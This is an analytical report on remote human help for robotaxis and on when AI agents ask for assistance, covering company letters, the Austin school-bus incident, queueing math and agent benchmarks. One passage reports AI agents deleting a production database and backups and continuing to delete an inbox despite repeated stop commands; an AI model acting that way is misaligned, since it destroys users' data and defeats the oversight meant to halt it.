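On 3 February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies to ask whether their remote staff could only advise a vehicle or could also change its path, and whether the companies ever let staff "tele-drive" it. All seven had replied by 26 March.

| Company | What remote staff can supply | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Information and advice to trucks | Impossible by design |
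| May Mobility | Suggestions, and approval of choices that the vehicle proposes | Impossible by design |
| Motional | Approval of the vehicle's plan, or a different path | Impossible by design |
| Nuro | "Limited, structured input" | Staff don't directly drive |
| Zoox | An assessment of the scene or a suggested path | Staff don't drive |
| Waymo | Facts, suggested paths and, in rare cases, a prompt to move at 2 mph | Denies that it has ever used it |
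| Tesla | Advice, a changed path, short nudges forwards or backwards | Allowed as a last resort, up to 10 mph |

Aurora rules out remote driving most firmly. Its trucks accept no remote control of steering, brakes or accelerator, so an intruder can't drive them from a distance either. If a remote specialist doesn't answer, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Aurora compares its specialists to the dispatchers who advise human truckers. Waymo rejects a comparison between its remote staff and aircraft dispatchers, because those dispatchers monitor a whole journey.

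May Mobility's staff have no access to the controls either, but they can give or withhold permission for choices that take a vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior". The ADS has to validate each suggestion and can reject, adjust or delay it.

Motional gives the clearest example of tactical help. When traffic blocks a pick-up area, one of its remote agents may ask for two lane changes in a row instead of waiting for the vehicle's own plan to work. Motional still says that its automated driving system (ADS) performs the entire driving task. That is defensible if "performs" means "completes and carries out", since the ADS won't proceed if it detects an object in the path, but it is hard to defend if the word covers everything in SAE International's list, because the remote agent decided to change lanes.

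BSI, the British standards body, counts monitoring as driving only when the person is ready to make an immediate, safety-critical intervention. Zoox's staff monitor its fleet but don't seem to meet this definition, because the company says they aren't "in the loop" until a vehicle requests help and don't have to respond in real time to prevent a collision.

All of this comes from the companies themselves, and outsiders can check little of it. Markey also asked for internal policies on the limits of remote intervention, such as speeds, zones and vehicle states, but Waymo and May Mobility withheld them as confidential, and Nuro gave few operational details. Waymo reports that TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audited its programme in 2025 against the consortium's best practice, including whether the work counted as remote assistance rather than remote driving. According to Waymo, the audit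 confirmed that it follows the best practice.

Tesla's letter is more specific about the limits on remote driving than most of the others. Its robotaxis don't have remote drivers in normal operation, but an operator may take direct control as the "final escalation maneuver" after every other kind of help has failed. The operator can take over only at 2 mph or less, and only if the automated driving system (ADS) grants access. The software then limits the vehicle to 10 mph. Elsewhere in the letter, Tesla writes slightly more strictly that direct input can start only when the vehicle is stationary. The system also checks the connection and the vehicle's health before it accepts any commands.

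That is remote driving under every definition here, whatever the speed. Tesla could still claim Level 4 if the car has already reached a safe stop by itself. But Tesla says the purpose is to move a vehicle promptly when it "may be in a compromising position", without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to arrive. If a stopped car is so badly placed that somebody has to move it at once, it is doubtful that it reached a minimal risk condition. On Bryant Walker Smith's stricter reading of that term, the remote driver might be completing the fallback for the car.

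Tesla lists nudges with commands such as unlocking the doors and rebooting the system, separately from direct control. But an operator who nudges a car backwards decides that it should move and in which direction. Tesla doesn't explain who watches for pedestrians behind the car.

Waymo's tool for moving a stopped car is the hardest case to classify. Waymo told Markey that no human can start driving one of its vehicles remotely. It also said that if a car has stopped on a high-speed road, in the lane next to the shoulder, a specially trained member of its US-based Event Response Team could "prompt" the car to move forward at 2 mph, for a short distance and at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. By February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

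In Waymo's favour, the agent has no steering wheel, and the word "prompt" suggests that the car carries out the movement. If the ADS still watches the road during those few metres and can refuse to go, the prompt is like a suggested path with a very low speed limit. But if the agent has to watch the traffic and stop the car when something approaches, she is like the driver with the key fob, and using the tool is remote driving. Waymo writes that its ADS refuses unsafe path suggestions, but it doesn't specify whether the ADS also refuses unsafe prompts. The British definition could count against Waymo, because accelerating or removing a brake is enough to make someone a remote driver, although Waymo could answer that its software does both.

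## When an agent asks for help and how well people answer

Remote help works only if the machine asks for it in time and a person answers well. Resolving a disputed delivery at the online shop, for example, takes several steps, and each can fail in a different way. The courier's record shows that a parcel arrived, but the customer insists that it didn't. The refund agent has to notice that the claim is unusual and ask the clerk about it. She reads the file, works out what probably happened and replies. The agent then checks her reply against the shop's rules and pays or refuses the refund.

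| Step | Failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent recognises an unusual case | Missed case | It takes the courier's record as conclusive and refuses the claim |
| It asks | Silent guess, or a useless question | It sees the conflict but guesses, or asks for an order number that it already has |
| The clerk grasps the situation | Misreading | She reads "delivered" and doesn't open the photograph, which shows another door |
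| She answers | Wrong or late answer | She refuses a valid claim, or replies after it has expired |
| The agent checks the answer | Unchecked advice | She types $2,000 for $200 and the agent accepts it |
| It acts | Ignored answer | She tells it to hold the payment and it pays anyway |

Wang and colleagues collected incidents that resemble several of these. An agent from the software company Lovable wrote a login check that admitted the people it should have blocked, and the error reached more than 170 apps before anyone noticed. A Cursor coding agent deleted a production database and its backups in about nine seconds, so a person watching would hardly have had time to object. An agent built on OpenClaw began deleting a Gmail inbox in bulk and kept going after repeated commands to stop. A better human helper would have made no difference in any of the three, because the Lovable and Cursor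 agents needed to ask before they acted and the OpenClaw agent needed to obey.

### Rules for asking

The simplest rule is a list of fixed triggers. The shop could require its agent to ask about every claim above $500 and every claim in which the customer contradicts the courier. The shop can test this list before launch, and it works even if the agent fails to recognize that it can't handle a claim. But the list covers only the cases its writers anticipated, which might not include a parcel that arrives on time with the wrong shoes inside.

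A confidence threshold is more flexible. The agent estimates the probability *p* that its decision is right, and asks when *p* is too low. How low depends on what a mistake costs. If *L* is the loss from an error and *c* is the cost of asking, then acting alone has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *L*, and the agent should ask when

(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*, which is the same as *p* < 1 − *c*/*L*.

With *L* = $200 and *c* = $4, the agent should ask whenever *p* is below 0.98. For a $20 mistake the threshold falls to 0.8, and for a $2,000 mistake it rises to 0.998. An agent that used a single threshold for every claim would ask too often about small sums and too rarely about large ones.

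This assumes the clerk is always right. If she gets a share *q* of her answers wrong, and her errors cost as much as the agent's, asking costs *c* + *qL*, and the threshold becomes 1 − *q* − *c*/*L*. With a clerk who errs 5% of the time, the agent should ask about a $200 decision only if it is less than 93% sure.

The downside of asking also depends on whether the machine has to wait. Waymo's letter to Senator Markey describes a car that asks about ambiguous scenes even when it could confidently proceed, keeps driving, and usually resolves the question before anybody replies. Asking has very little downside for such a car, so by this rule it should ask often. Each second without an answer is worse for a car that has already stopped in a traffic lane, although it may have no better option.

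The harder problem is calibrating *p*, the agent's estimated probability that its decision is right. An agent that reports 99% confidence in decisions that are right only 80% of the time will almost never ask for help, whatever the threshold.

### KnowNo and conformal prediction

In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) dealt with overconfidence by comparing a system's stated confidence with its record. Their method, KnowNo, was for robots that get their plans from a language model. In an experiment that Tech Briefs describes, a person in an office kitchen told a robot arm on wheels to put the bowl in the microwave. The counter held two bowls, one metal and one plastic. The planner produced four possible actions with a probability for each, and the robot asked a question because the two most probable actions differed only in the choice of bowl.

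The statistical technique behind KnowNo is called conformal prediction. The refund shop could use it like this:

1. Take 99 past claims with known right answers, and note the probability that the agent gave to the right decision in each.
2. Rank those probabilities from highest to lowest and use the 90th as a cut-off. Suppose it is 0.25.
3. For a new claim, keep every possible decision that the agent rates at 0.25 or more.
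4. If exactly one decision remains, carry it out. Otherwise ask the clerk.

An agent that rates "pay" at 0.9 pays the claim, because no other decision is above the cut-off. If it rates "pay" at 0.6, "refuse" at 0.3 and "refund half" at 0.1, only "refund half" is dropped, so it asks a person to choose between the other two. As long as new claims resemble the old ones used to set the cut-off, the decisions kept will include the right one at least 90% of the time. An overconfident agent gets a lower cut-off because it gave some right decisions very low probabilities, so it keeps more decisions and asks more often. The method in *Robots That Ask For Help* also aims to keep as few decisions as possible on average, since keeping extra ones leads to unnecessary questions.

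The guarantee improves on trusting the model's own confidence, but it is an average over all cases. Suppose 20 claims in every 1,000 are unusual. An agent could meet a 98% guarantee by getting every ordinary claim right and every unusual one wrong, so the guarantee might not protect the customer with the disputed parcel. The shop could calibrate the agent separately on unusual claims, but the agent would then have to recognise them, which it may not be able to do. The guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble old ones, which is least likely to hold for events like unannounced roadworks.

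### Whether language-model agents ask

Chat assistants used to ask few clarifying questions. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of whether assistants leave people in control, the average score for asking them was 24.2%, and twelve of the older models scored under 10%. The newest models at the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 62% and 81%. But an older Claude model that had scored 67% did worse after almost any addition to the request, even a word limit.

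An agent in the middle of a job faces a harder test, because it may not discover what is missing until it has started. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took 300 programming and database tasks and removed, blurred or contradicted three to five essential details in each. One task asks for a count of "quick pit stops" without saying how short a quick one is. The agent could question a simulated colleague, itself a language model, which supplied a missing detail if the question was aimed at it and otherwise replied "irrelevant question". The results for the database tasks were:

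| Model | Tasks passed with every detail supplied | Tasks passed when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions aimed at a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

No model passed even 10% of the programming tasks when it had to ask for help. The two GPT models mostly went ahead without detecting the gaps. Gemini detected more of them in the database tasks, but its questions were broad or poorly targeted.

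The pass rates understate how well the agents do, because an agent that fills three gaps out of four fails the task just as one that fills none does. The share of gaps found is a fairer measure, but it is still low. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the description of a database task but couldn't look at the database, it found only 11% of the gaps. A company that lets its agent ask questions only at the start of a job would therefore miss most of the occasions for asking. Training does seem to improve how agents ask. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for well-aimed questions, and it asked better ones and passed more tasks, including in a domain on which they hadn't trained it.

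Those models date from early 2026. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for simulated users, includes newer ones. On information tasks, where the users left the most unsaid, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model exceeded 5%. Of the 609 questions the models asked in total, only 24% concerned something the user had left out. More than half were about a requirement the user had already stated.

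Asking questions didn't reliably improve agents' scores. On the same tasks, four models scored higher in runs where they asked a question, and five scored lower. This was partly because 9% of the simulated users' answers contradicted the task, and runs with a contradictory answer scored about half as well as the rest. These contradictions may make the test unfair to the agents, though real customers and clerks also contradict themselves.

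The agents did much better when told to check. They asked in 78% of runs when the user wanted to review an action first, against 16% when the user told them to act. So a fixed trigger is still worth having, even for a capable agent, but it is not a complete safeguard, because the agents failed to ask in about a fifth of the runs when the user wanted a review.

### A thousand refund claims

Suppose the shop receives 1,000 claims, 20 of them unusual. Its agent flags 90% of the unusual claims and 1% of the ordinary ones. The clerk gets about 28 requests for help, 18 on unusual claims and the rest on ordinary ones. The agent settles the other 2 unusual claims without asking.

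The shop can use the earlier prices of $4 for a question and $200 for an error to compare this agent's way of asking with others. The comparison assumes that the clerk is always right and the agent gets every ordinary claim right and every missed unusual claim wrong.

| Asking rule | Requests | Unusual claims missed | Cost of asking | Cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 20 | $0 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
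| Ask about everything | 1,000 | 0 | $4,000 | $0 | $4,000 |
| Flag 90% of unusual and 1% of ordinary claims | 28 | 2 | $112 | $400 | $512 |
| Flag 95% of unusual and 5% of ordinary claims | 68 | 1 | $272 | $200 | $472 |

At these prices one missed claim costs as much as fifty questions, so the shop should put up with a good many needless requests. Trinh and colleagues score asking differently. Their measure, Ask-F1, combines the share of questions that are useful (precision) with the share of gaps found (recall):

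Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The agent that makes 28 requests has a precision of about 65%, a recall of 90% and an Ask-F1 of about 75%. The more cautious agent, which makes 68 requests, has an Ask-F1 of 43% but costs the shop less. Ask-F1 is a sensible way to stop an agent from passing a test by asking about everything, but it doesn't account for what an error costs a particular business.

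However, the cautious agent's advantage is only $40, and it assumes the clerk makes no mistakes. She now reads 49 ordinary claims along with 19 unusual ones. If reading so many ordinary claims makes her less careful and she misjudges one unusual claim, the shop loses another $200, which is more than the agent saved.

No level of autonomy reflects the 28 requests or the 2 missed claims. The driving levels and the scales for agents describe who is supposed to do what, and the clerk's intended role could be the same under every rule in the table except "ask about everything". Counting requests alone would be misleading, because an agent that misses more unusual claims asks the clerk less often and so looks more independent.

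### Milliseconds and seconds

When a car asks for help, the answer has to reach it before the scene changes. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the seven companies' replies to him, compares the delay between car and helper. Typical one-way delays range from 100 milliseconds to at least 300. May Mobility reported 100 to 140 milliseconds, with a worst case of 500, and Nuro reported 200. Motional's signals took 300 milliseconds to travel from the vehicle to the helper and 80 to return. Waymo gave a median of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. Aurora and Tesla gave neither an average nor a worst case.

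The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote *driving* dangerous. It notes that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance, and raises a reasonable concern that each company has in effect set its own limit. But the connection accounts for only a small part of the wait. Waymo's figures exclude the time needed to assign the request and the time a person takes to look at the scene and reply. Waymo says the average is "a matter of seconds" when these are included.

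At 30 mph a car covers about 3.4 metres in 250 milliseconds and 67 metres in five seconds. If Waymo moved every helper from the Philippines to Arizona, the signal's round trip would be about a fifth of a second shorter. A helper who has to look at the picture twice, rather than understanding it at once, adds far more delay than that.

The companies reply that the car doesn't need the answer to stay safe. Aurora, Nuro, Motional and Zoox told Markey in their letters that their vehicles can reach a safe state without a connection. Markey's office objects that this assumes a car can always find somewhere to pull off without advice. The objection has some force on a blocked street, but it applies to cars that get no answer, not to those that get a quick, wrong answer and so have no reason to stop.

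### The school bus in Austin

That happened in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. According to a preliminary account from the US National Transportation Safety Board, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a school bus had stopped on East Oltorf Street shortly before eight in the morning to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop for it.

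Three other cars passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car passed. A remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then set off and passed the bus with the stop arms still extended, and the car behind it did the same. Nobody was hurt. Texas law requires drivers to stay stopped in this situation, so all six cars broke the law.

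The system worked as its designers would want until the agent answered. The car detected that it might be in a special situation, stopped, and asked a clear question that a person could answer in one word. The failures came when the agent gave the wrong answer and the car acted on it.

It is still unknown why the helper got it wrong. Markey's office asks whether the helper had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. Neither looks like a promising explanation. Waymo's helpers without US licences work in the Philippines, and this one was in Michigan. The car had also stopped before it asked for help, and the arms were still out when it left. The helper may have had a poor view or may have hurried. The NTSB hasn't determined the probable cause.

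All seven companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo wrote that its system "can also reject" suggestions and is designed to refuse unsafe paths. Zoox went further, saying its robotaxi wouldn't act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Markey's office argues that the school bus case casts doubt on these assurances.

Waymo's claim about unsafe paths could be true, since a car can compare a suggested path with what its sensors detect and refuse to drive into a cyclist. But that would not have protected the children. The road past the bus was probably clear, as five other drivers found. The movement was dangerous because of what the lights and arms meant, and the car had asked for help because it was unsure of that, so it had nothing better to check the answer against. Zoox's broader claim is hard to believe of any car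 that asks people for facts.

A car could still treat the answer as evidence and weigh it against its own. Suppose that it puts the chance of active signals at 70% when it asks, and that agents misjudge such scenes 5% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are on is

(0.7 × 0.05) / (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95) ≈ 11%.

An 11% risk is far too high when children are nearby and the car could wait for the bus to move. Under the cost rule, the car should ask again, and a second, independent "No" would bring the risk below 1%. But two agents who look at the same blurred image aren't independent, so the actual risk would be higher. The car could also be stricter about answers that let it move than about answers that tell it to stay.

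The remote agent may deserve less of the blame. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to correct their behaviour around school buses. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the federal road-safety regulator later opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked, because most of the violations came after Waymo said it was complete. Austin's school district had recorded 19 violations. The number that involved a remote agent isn't public, so the software may well have failed by itself in most of them. Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026.

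### People who stop checking

The Austin agent answered one question badly, but research on automation is more concerned with people who stop looking properly because the machine is nearly always right. Hsu and colleagues cite Bainbridge's analysis of the supervisor's role, experiments on complacency, and studies of drivers who had to take over from automation. They conclude that a person who monitors a competent system becomes a worse fallback, slower and more inclined to approve by reflex. Wang and colleagues similarly conclude from earlier studies that the better a system performs, the less prepared people are to take over from it. In one incident they describe, a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot routinely for months had his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds during 37 minutes of the trip on which he died.

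This evidence applies to some helpers better than others. Level 2 drivers, and clerks who approve every step of an agent's work, watch a machine that rarely needs correcting. Waymo assistants don't watch a car between requests, so they have less opportunity to get bored. Their difficulty is answering within seconds about a street they may never have seen, then moving on to a car somewhere else. They can still become complacent if nearly every question has the same answer.

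How companies organise the work may matter as much as the connection speed. Waymo judges its human agents on correctness and handling time. A company needs some measure of speed, but judging handling time could reward an agent for replying before she has looked carefully. Waymo also suspends an agent's certification as soon as she makes a mistake, and requires retraining. Aurora's specialists work twelve-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work under eight hours, with a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. None of the companies has published error rates for its helpers, so outsiders can't compare the results.

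### Grading from approval logs

Hsu and colleagues grade a deployment partly on how carefully people review the agent's actions. A deployment at T2, where a person approves every material action, counts as T3 once the person approves actions without considering them. To stay at T2, it needs logs of reviewers taking time over their approvals and sometimes editing or rejecting what the agent proposes.

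Suggested ways to judge how well people review an agent's proposals include checking how long each approval takes, how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal, and whether the screen names the thing that the action will affect. These signs can mislead. If 99% of an agent's proposals are right, there is a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) that a careful clerk will have no reason to reject any in a run of 200. Her rejection rate would then be zero, the same as that of a colleague who approves everything without reading it.

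Hsu and colleagues also propose a better test, in which the firm plants wrong proposals and intercepts them before they can do harm. If the shop mixes 20 bad refunds into the clerk's queue, a clerk who usually reads the files might catch 18, while one who clicks "yes" to everything will catch none. A robotaxi company could similarly mix recorded scenes with known answers, such as a stopped school bus, into its live requests. Hsu and colleagues don't set a pass mark for any of these signs, so two banks with the same logs could still choose different tiers.

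J3016 instead grades the role that the design gives the user, so a buyer can know the level in advance. A grade based on logs has to wait until people have used the system for a while, and it may change when a conscientious clerk is away. But customers, bank examiners and others who rely on the clerk's check need to know whether she is really checking, which the design can't show.

The weak point in the log rule is that it promotes the deployment to T3. A T3 agent is supposed to recognise uncertainty and hazards and call for help when it meets them, but no one has tested whether this agent can. An agent built to stop before every action may lack that ability, because its designers expected the clerk to notice any trouble. When she stops reading its requests, it still asks about every action, but nobody considers the answer. "Unprofiled" would be a more accurate status until the firm shows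 that the agent can pick out the cases that need a person, or gets the clerk to read the requests again.

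## How much human help a system uses

The help rate measures how often, or for what share of its work, a system receives human help. It can be based on the number of requests or the time they take. The driving levels don't depend on the number of requests, so a robotaxi that requests a path once a month and one that does so on every trip can both be at Level 4.

There are several ways to calculate how much human help a system uses, and they can make the same car look very different. Suppose a robotaxi averages 15 mph, including stops, and asks for help once every 20 miles, and a helper spends 30 seconds on each request. Twenty miles take 80 minutes, so the car gets 30 seconds of help every 80 minutes.

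| Measure | Result for this car | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per mile | One every 20 miles | How long the help takes and whether it changes anything |
| Share of working time with help | 0.6% | Whether the help came at the one hard moment of the trip |
| Machines per helper | Up to 160 | How many machines ask at once |
| Share of tasks finished without help | 61% of ten-mile rides | How much help the other rides got |

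The 61% comes from assuming that requests arrive at random. A ten-mile ride has half a request on average, so the chance of none is e^(−0.5), or about 0.61.

The company could correctly advertise that its car drives without help 99.4% of the time, and a critic could just as correctly reply that four rides in ten needed a person. The share of rides that need help also depends on their length. If passengers took only two-mile trips, the same car would finish 90% of them without help. This makes it hard to compare a refund agent, which settles a claim in moments, with a coding agent that works on one job all afternoon.

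Companies also have to decide which requests to count, since a car may resolve the problem before a person answers. Suppose a car sends 100 requests, helpers answer 20, and 5 of those answers change its path. Its help rate could be based on 100, 20 or 5. Waymo's letter to Senator Markey also describes some requests that have little to do with driving, such as a check on whether the cabin is clean.

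None of these measures counts the help that a system needed but didn't ask for.

### Waymo's staffing figures

On 17 February 2026, Waymo published figures from which outsiders can calculate a limit on how much remote human help its vehicles use. It had about 70 remote helpers on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. Each week, the vehicles drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides.

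That is about 43 vehicles per helper. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 70 × 168 = 11,760 hours a week, which gives, on average, at most

11,760 × 60 / 400,000 ≈ 1.8 minutes of helper time per ride, or

11,760 × 3,600 / 4,000,000 ≈ 11 seconds per mile.

These averages are upper limits because they count every minute on duty, including time spent waiting for the next request. They also include the Event Response Team, which talks to the police, arranges tows and collects data for regulators. The true averages must be lower and could be far lower. But these limits cover only remote staff, so they leave out the roadside workers who retrieve stuck cars. And since they are averages, a single ride could have taken ten minutes of someone's time.

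A ceiling on helper time only loosely limits the number of requests. If each request took 30 seconds, there would be about three and a half requests per ride if helpers were never idle, or about one every three rides if they were busy only a tenth of the time. Waymo's figures fit either case. The number could be higher still, because requests that a car resolves before anyone looks at them may use no helper time.

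The figure of 43 vehicles per helper also somewhat overstates how many cars on the road each helper supports, because it includes cars that are parked or charging. Four million miles a week is about 23,800 miles an hour. At an assumed average of 15 mph, about 1,600 cars would be on the road at a typical moment, or 23 for each helper.

In November 2023, a few weeks after California suspended its driverless permits, Cruise told CNBC that its cars started a remote assistance session every four to five miles and spent 2 to 4% of their time in these sessions. It said it had one helper for every 15 to 20 cars. The session figures are consistent with one another. At 15 mph, a car covers four and a half miles in 18 minutes, and 3% of that is about half a minute per session. Cruise has since stopped running robotaxis.

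Cruise's cars received help 2 to 4% of the time, which at 15 mph comes to about 5 to 10 seconds per mile. Waymo's staffing allows at most 11 seconds per mile. Judging by staffing alone, Waymo's cars in 2026 could have used as much help per mile as Cruise's did in 2023, though they may well have used much less. Waymo told Markey that software improvements had "materially reduced" requests per mile, but it gave neither the old rate nor the new one.

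### What the companies withheld

Senator Edward J. Markey had asked the seven companies for the number of remote assistance sessions per mile or per trip, and the share of those sessions in which a person's input changed the vehicle's driving plan. According to his office, all seven refused to give the frequency. Aurora wrote only that it varies, and Tesla did not answer the question in its letter. Waymo and May Mobility called the data confidential.

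Motional came closest to reporting how much human help its system uses. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions involved help with unusual static obstacles, and by March 2026 that share had fallen to about 6%. Motional presents this as progress, and it probably is, but the shares don't show how often its vehicles needed help. If 90 of every 100 interactions in 2022 concerned obstacles, the same drop could mean that the total fell from 100 to about 11, with the other ten unchanged, or rose to 1,500, with the 90 unchanged.

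Markey's office objects that the companies are hiding information about their vehicles' "true level of autonomy", and that frequent help undermines their claims to autonomy even if nobody drives the cars remotely. These objections are mistaken about SAE International's levels, but few members of the public think of those levels when they hear "autonomy". Someone told that a car drives itself would probably want to know if it gets advice from a person every few miles.

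May Mobility replied that its rate changes continually as the technology improves, and that the industry has no standard way of measuring sessions, so the numbers "aren't comparable and could be misleading". The second point is fair, because a company that counts every request would look worse than one that counts only answers, even if their cars were identical. But this is a reason to agree on definitions, or at least to publish each figure with its definition. Even a figure that can't be compared with a competitor's could show whether a company's cars need less help than they did a year ago.

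Waymo says the raw number of requests is "not material" to understanding how well its system performs, because the cars resolve most of them alone. It also says that disclosure would give competitors "deep insights" into its engineering progress. These arguments are in tension. Perhaps outsiders would learn little from a single total, but competitors would learn a lot from a breakdown by city and hour, in which case Waymo could publish the total.

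On 31 March 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he had asked the federal road-safety regulator to investigate remote assistance and was preparing a bill with "robust reporting requirements".

### Fan-out and queues

Companies care about the help rate partly because it limits how many machines one person can look after. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, called this number **fan-out** in a 2003 paper on measuring how people work with robots. If a robot can work for a time *N* before it needs attention, and a person then has to spend a time *I* on it, the fan-out is

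(*N* + *I*) / *I*.

A car that gets 30 seconds of help in every 80 minutes has a fan-out of 160. Cruise's cars, which were in a session 2 to 4% of the time, would have had a fan-out of 25 to 50. Cruise actually had one helper for every 15 to 20 cars, so its helpers would have been busy 30 to 80% of the time.

It needed that slack because fan-out assumes that machines take turns. In practice two cars sometimes call at once and one of them has to wait. Queueing theory gives a standard result for a lone helper whose requests arrive at random and vary in length. If she is busy for a share *u* of her time and a request takes *s* on average, the average wait before she starts on it is

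*s* × *u* / (1 − *u*).

When one helper handles 30-second requests, a car waits 30 seconds on average if she is busy half the time, but four and a half minutes if she is busy 90% of the time. If 70 helpers share a single queue and are each busy 90% of the time, the average wait is only one or two seconds, because one of them is nearly always about to finish. Waymo uses a shared pool like this, but it sends each request only to helpers certified for that type, so the pool for a given request is smaller than the whole staff.

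All of this assumes that cars need help independently. A power cut, a flood or a bad software update can make hundreds of them request help in the same minute. Seventy helpers who take 30 seconds over each request can handle 140 a minute. If 1,000 cars request help at once, the last waits about seven minutes, and the average wait is about half that.

If 200 requests keep arriving every minute for an hour, the backlog grows by 60 a minute and reaches 3,600. If the rate then falls to 70 a minute, the helpers need another 51 minutes to catch up. Some cars would resolve their own questions in the meantime and leave the queue, but others might be stopped in a junction while they wait.

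Zoox told Markey that it tracks how busy its helpers are in real time. If they are too busy, it can call in more of them, move sessions to another centre, or make fewer robotaxis available. Reducing the number of cars effectively shortens the queue, but it works best when Zoox sees the surge coming, because it can't immediately withdraw cars that are already carrying passengers.

### The San Francisco power cut

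Waymo faced such a surge on 20 December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco affected up to 130,000 customers at one point. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of several robotaxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. A resident told Fortune (2025) that five Waymo cars were crowding the junction outside his home, and that his Uber driver had to swerve through them to pick him up.

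A few days later, Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reported that the cars' requests to confirm that they could cross dark signals came in a "concentrated spike", and that late replies added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

Waymo hasn't published the number of requests, the length of the delays or how many helpers were on duty. But the 7,000 or so dark signals that its cars crossed that day don't look like enough to explain the backlog. With the staffing that Waymo reported in February, and at 30 seconds a request, the helpers could have answered one question about each signal in about 50 minutes. It seems more likely that the requests were bunched together, or that many took much longer than 30 seconds. The blocked streets may also have led to more requests. Waymo says police officers had to direct traffic at some junctions, and a car that stops to wait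 for an answer can block the car behind it, which may then add its own request to the queue.

City officials had urged residents to stay off the streets, and Waymo paused its service. It directed its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. The company told Fortune that most active trips had finished by then.

Waymo traces the problem to a cautious early rule that had cars ask human helpers for confirmation at dark traffic signals. This had worked in smaller power cuts, when the fleet was presumably smaller too. Waymo has now changed the software to take regional power cuts into account, so that cars can cross "more decisively". The steps it listed after the power cut don't include hiring more helpers.

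The change should reduce the backlog next time, and it will also lower Waymo's help rate. The cars could already handle a dark signal, so the lower rate will partly reflect a decision to ask less often. Whether this is wise depends on how many mistakes the confirmations used to catch, a figure Waymo also hasn't published. If helpers almost always answered "yes, go", the requests mostly added delay, but if they stopped one car in a hundred from pulling out in front of another vehicle, Waymo has removed a useful check.

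### Measurements of software agents

More data is available for software agents, because two AI companies have published their own measurements. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers its coding agent, Claude Code, and other agents that customers build on its models. Much of it concerns the length of a "turn", the time from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Turn length is similar to the time *N* in the fan-out formula, except that a turn can also end because the job is done.

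| Measure for Claude Code | Result | On its face, the agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Median turn | About 45 seconds, with little change | The same amount of help |
| Longest turns (99.9th percentile) | From under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026 | Less help |
| Sessions in which the user lets every action through automatically | About 20% for new users, over 40% for experienced ones | Less help |
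| Turns that the user interrupts | About 5% for new users, 9% for experienced ones | More help |
| Human interventions per session among Anthropic's staff | From 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025 | Less help |

Experienced users approve fewer individual actions but interrupt more often, so whether a study finds more or less human help depends on which of the two it counts. Anthropic attributes this pattern to people watching for trouble instead of checking each step. That is plausible, though Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also give the agent harder jobs, which would call for more interruptions anyway.

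Turn length is an imperfect measure of independence. A faster model finishes the same work in a shorter turn, so it appears less independent. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January, which Anthropic suggests was because its user base had doubled and people had returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A count of these stops combines very different kinds of help. The agent offers a choice between approaches in 35% of them and asks for a password or other access in 12%. An agent that needs a password may still be fully able to do the job. Some interruptions by users aren't help at all, such as the 5% in which they change what they want.

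Anthropic could study agents built by its customers only through single actions, known as tool calls, which it couldn't link into whole jobs. In a sample of nearly a million calls, a person appeared to be involved in some way in 73%. The share was lower for complex work (67%) than for the simplest (87%), perhaps because people don't want to approve hundreds of steps one at a time. Claude classified the calls, and manual checks found that it sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats the figures as upper bounds, but they leave out any review of the finished work by a customer's staff, which Anthropic can't see.

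All of this describes one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) has newer figures for agents that its own researchers use. In the previous six months, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. The hours are an estimate of how long a person would take, not how long the agent ran.

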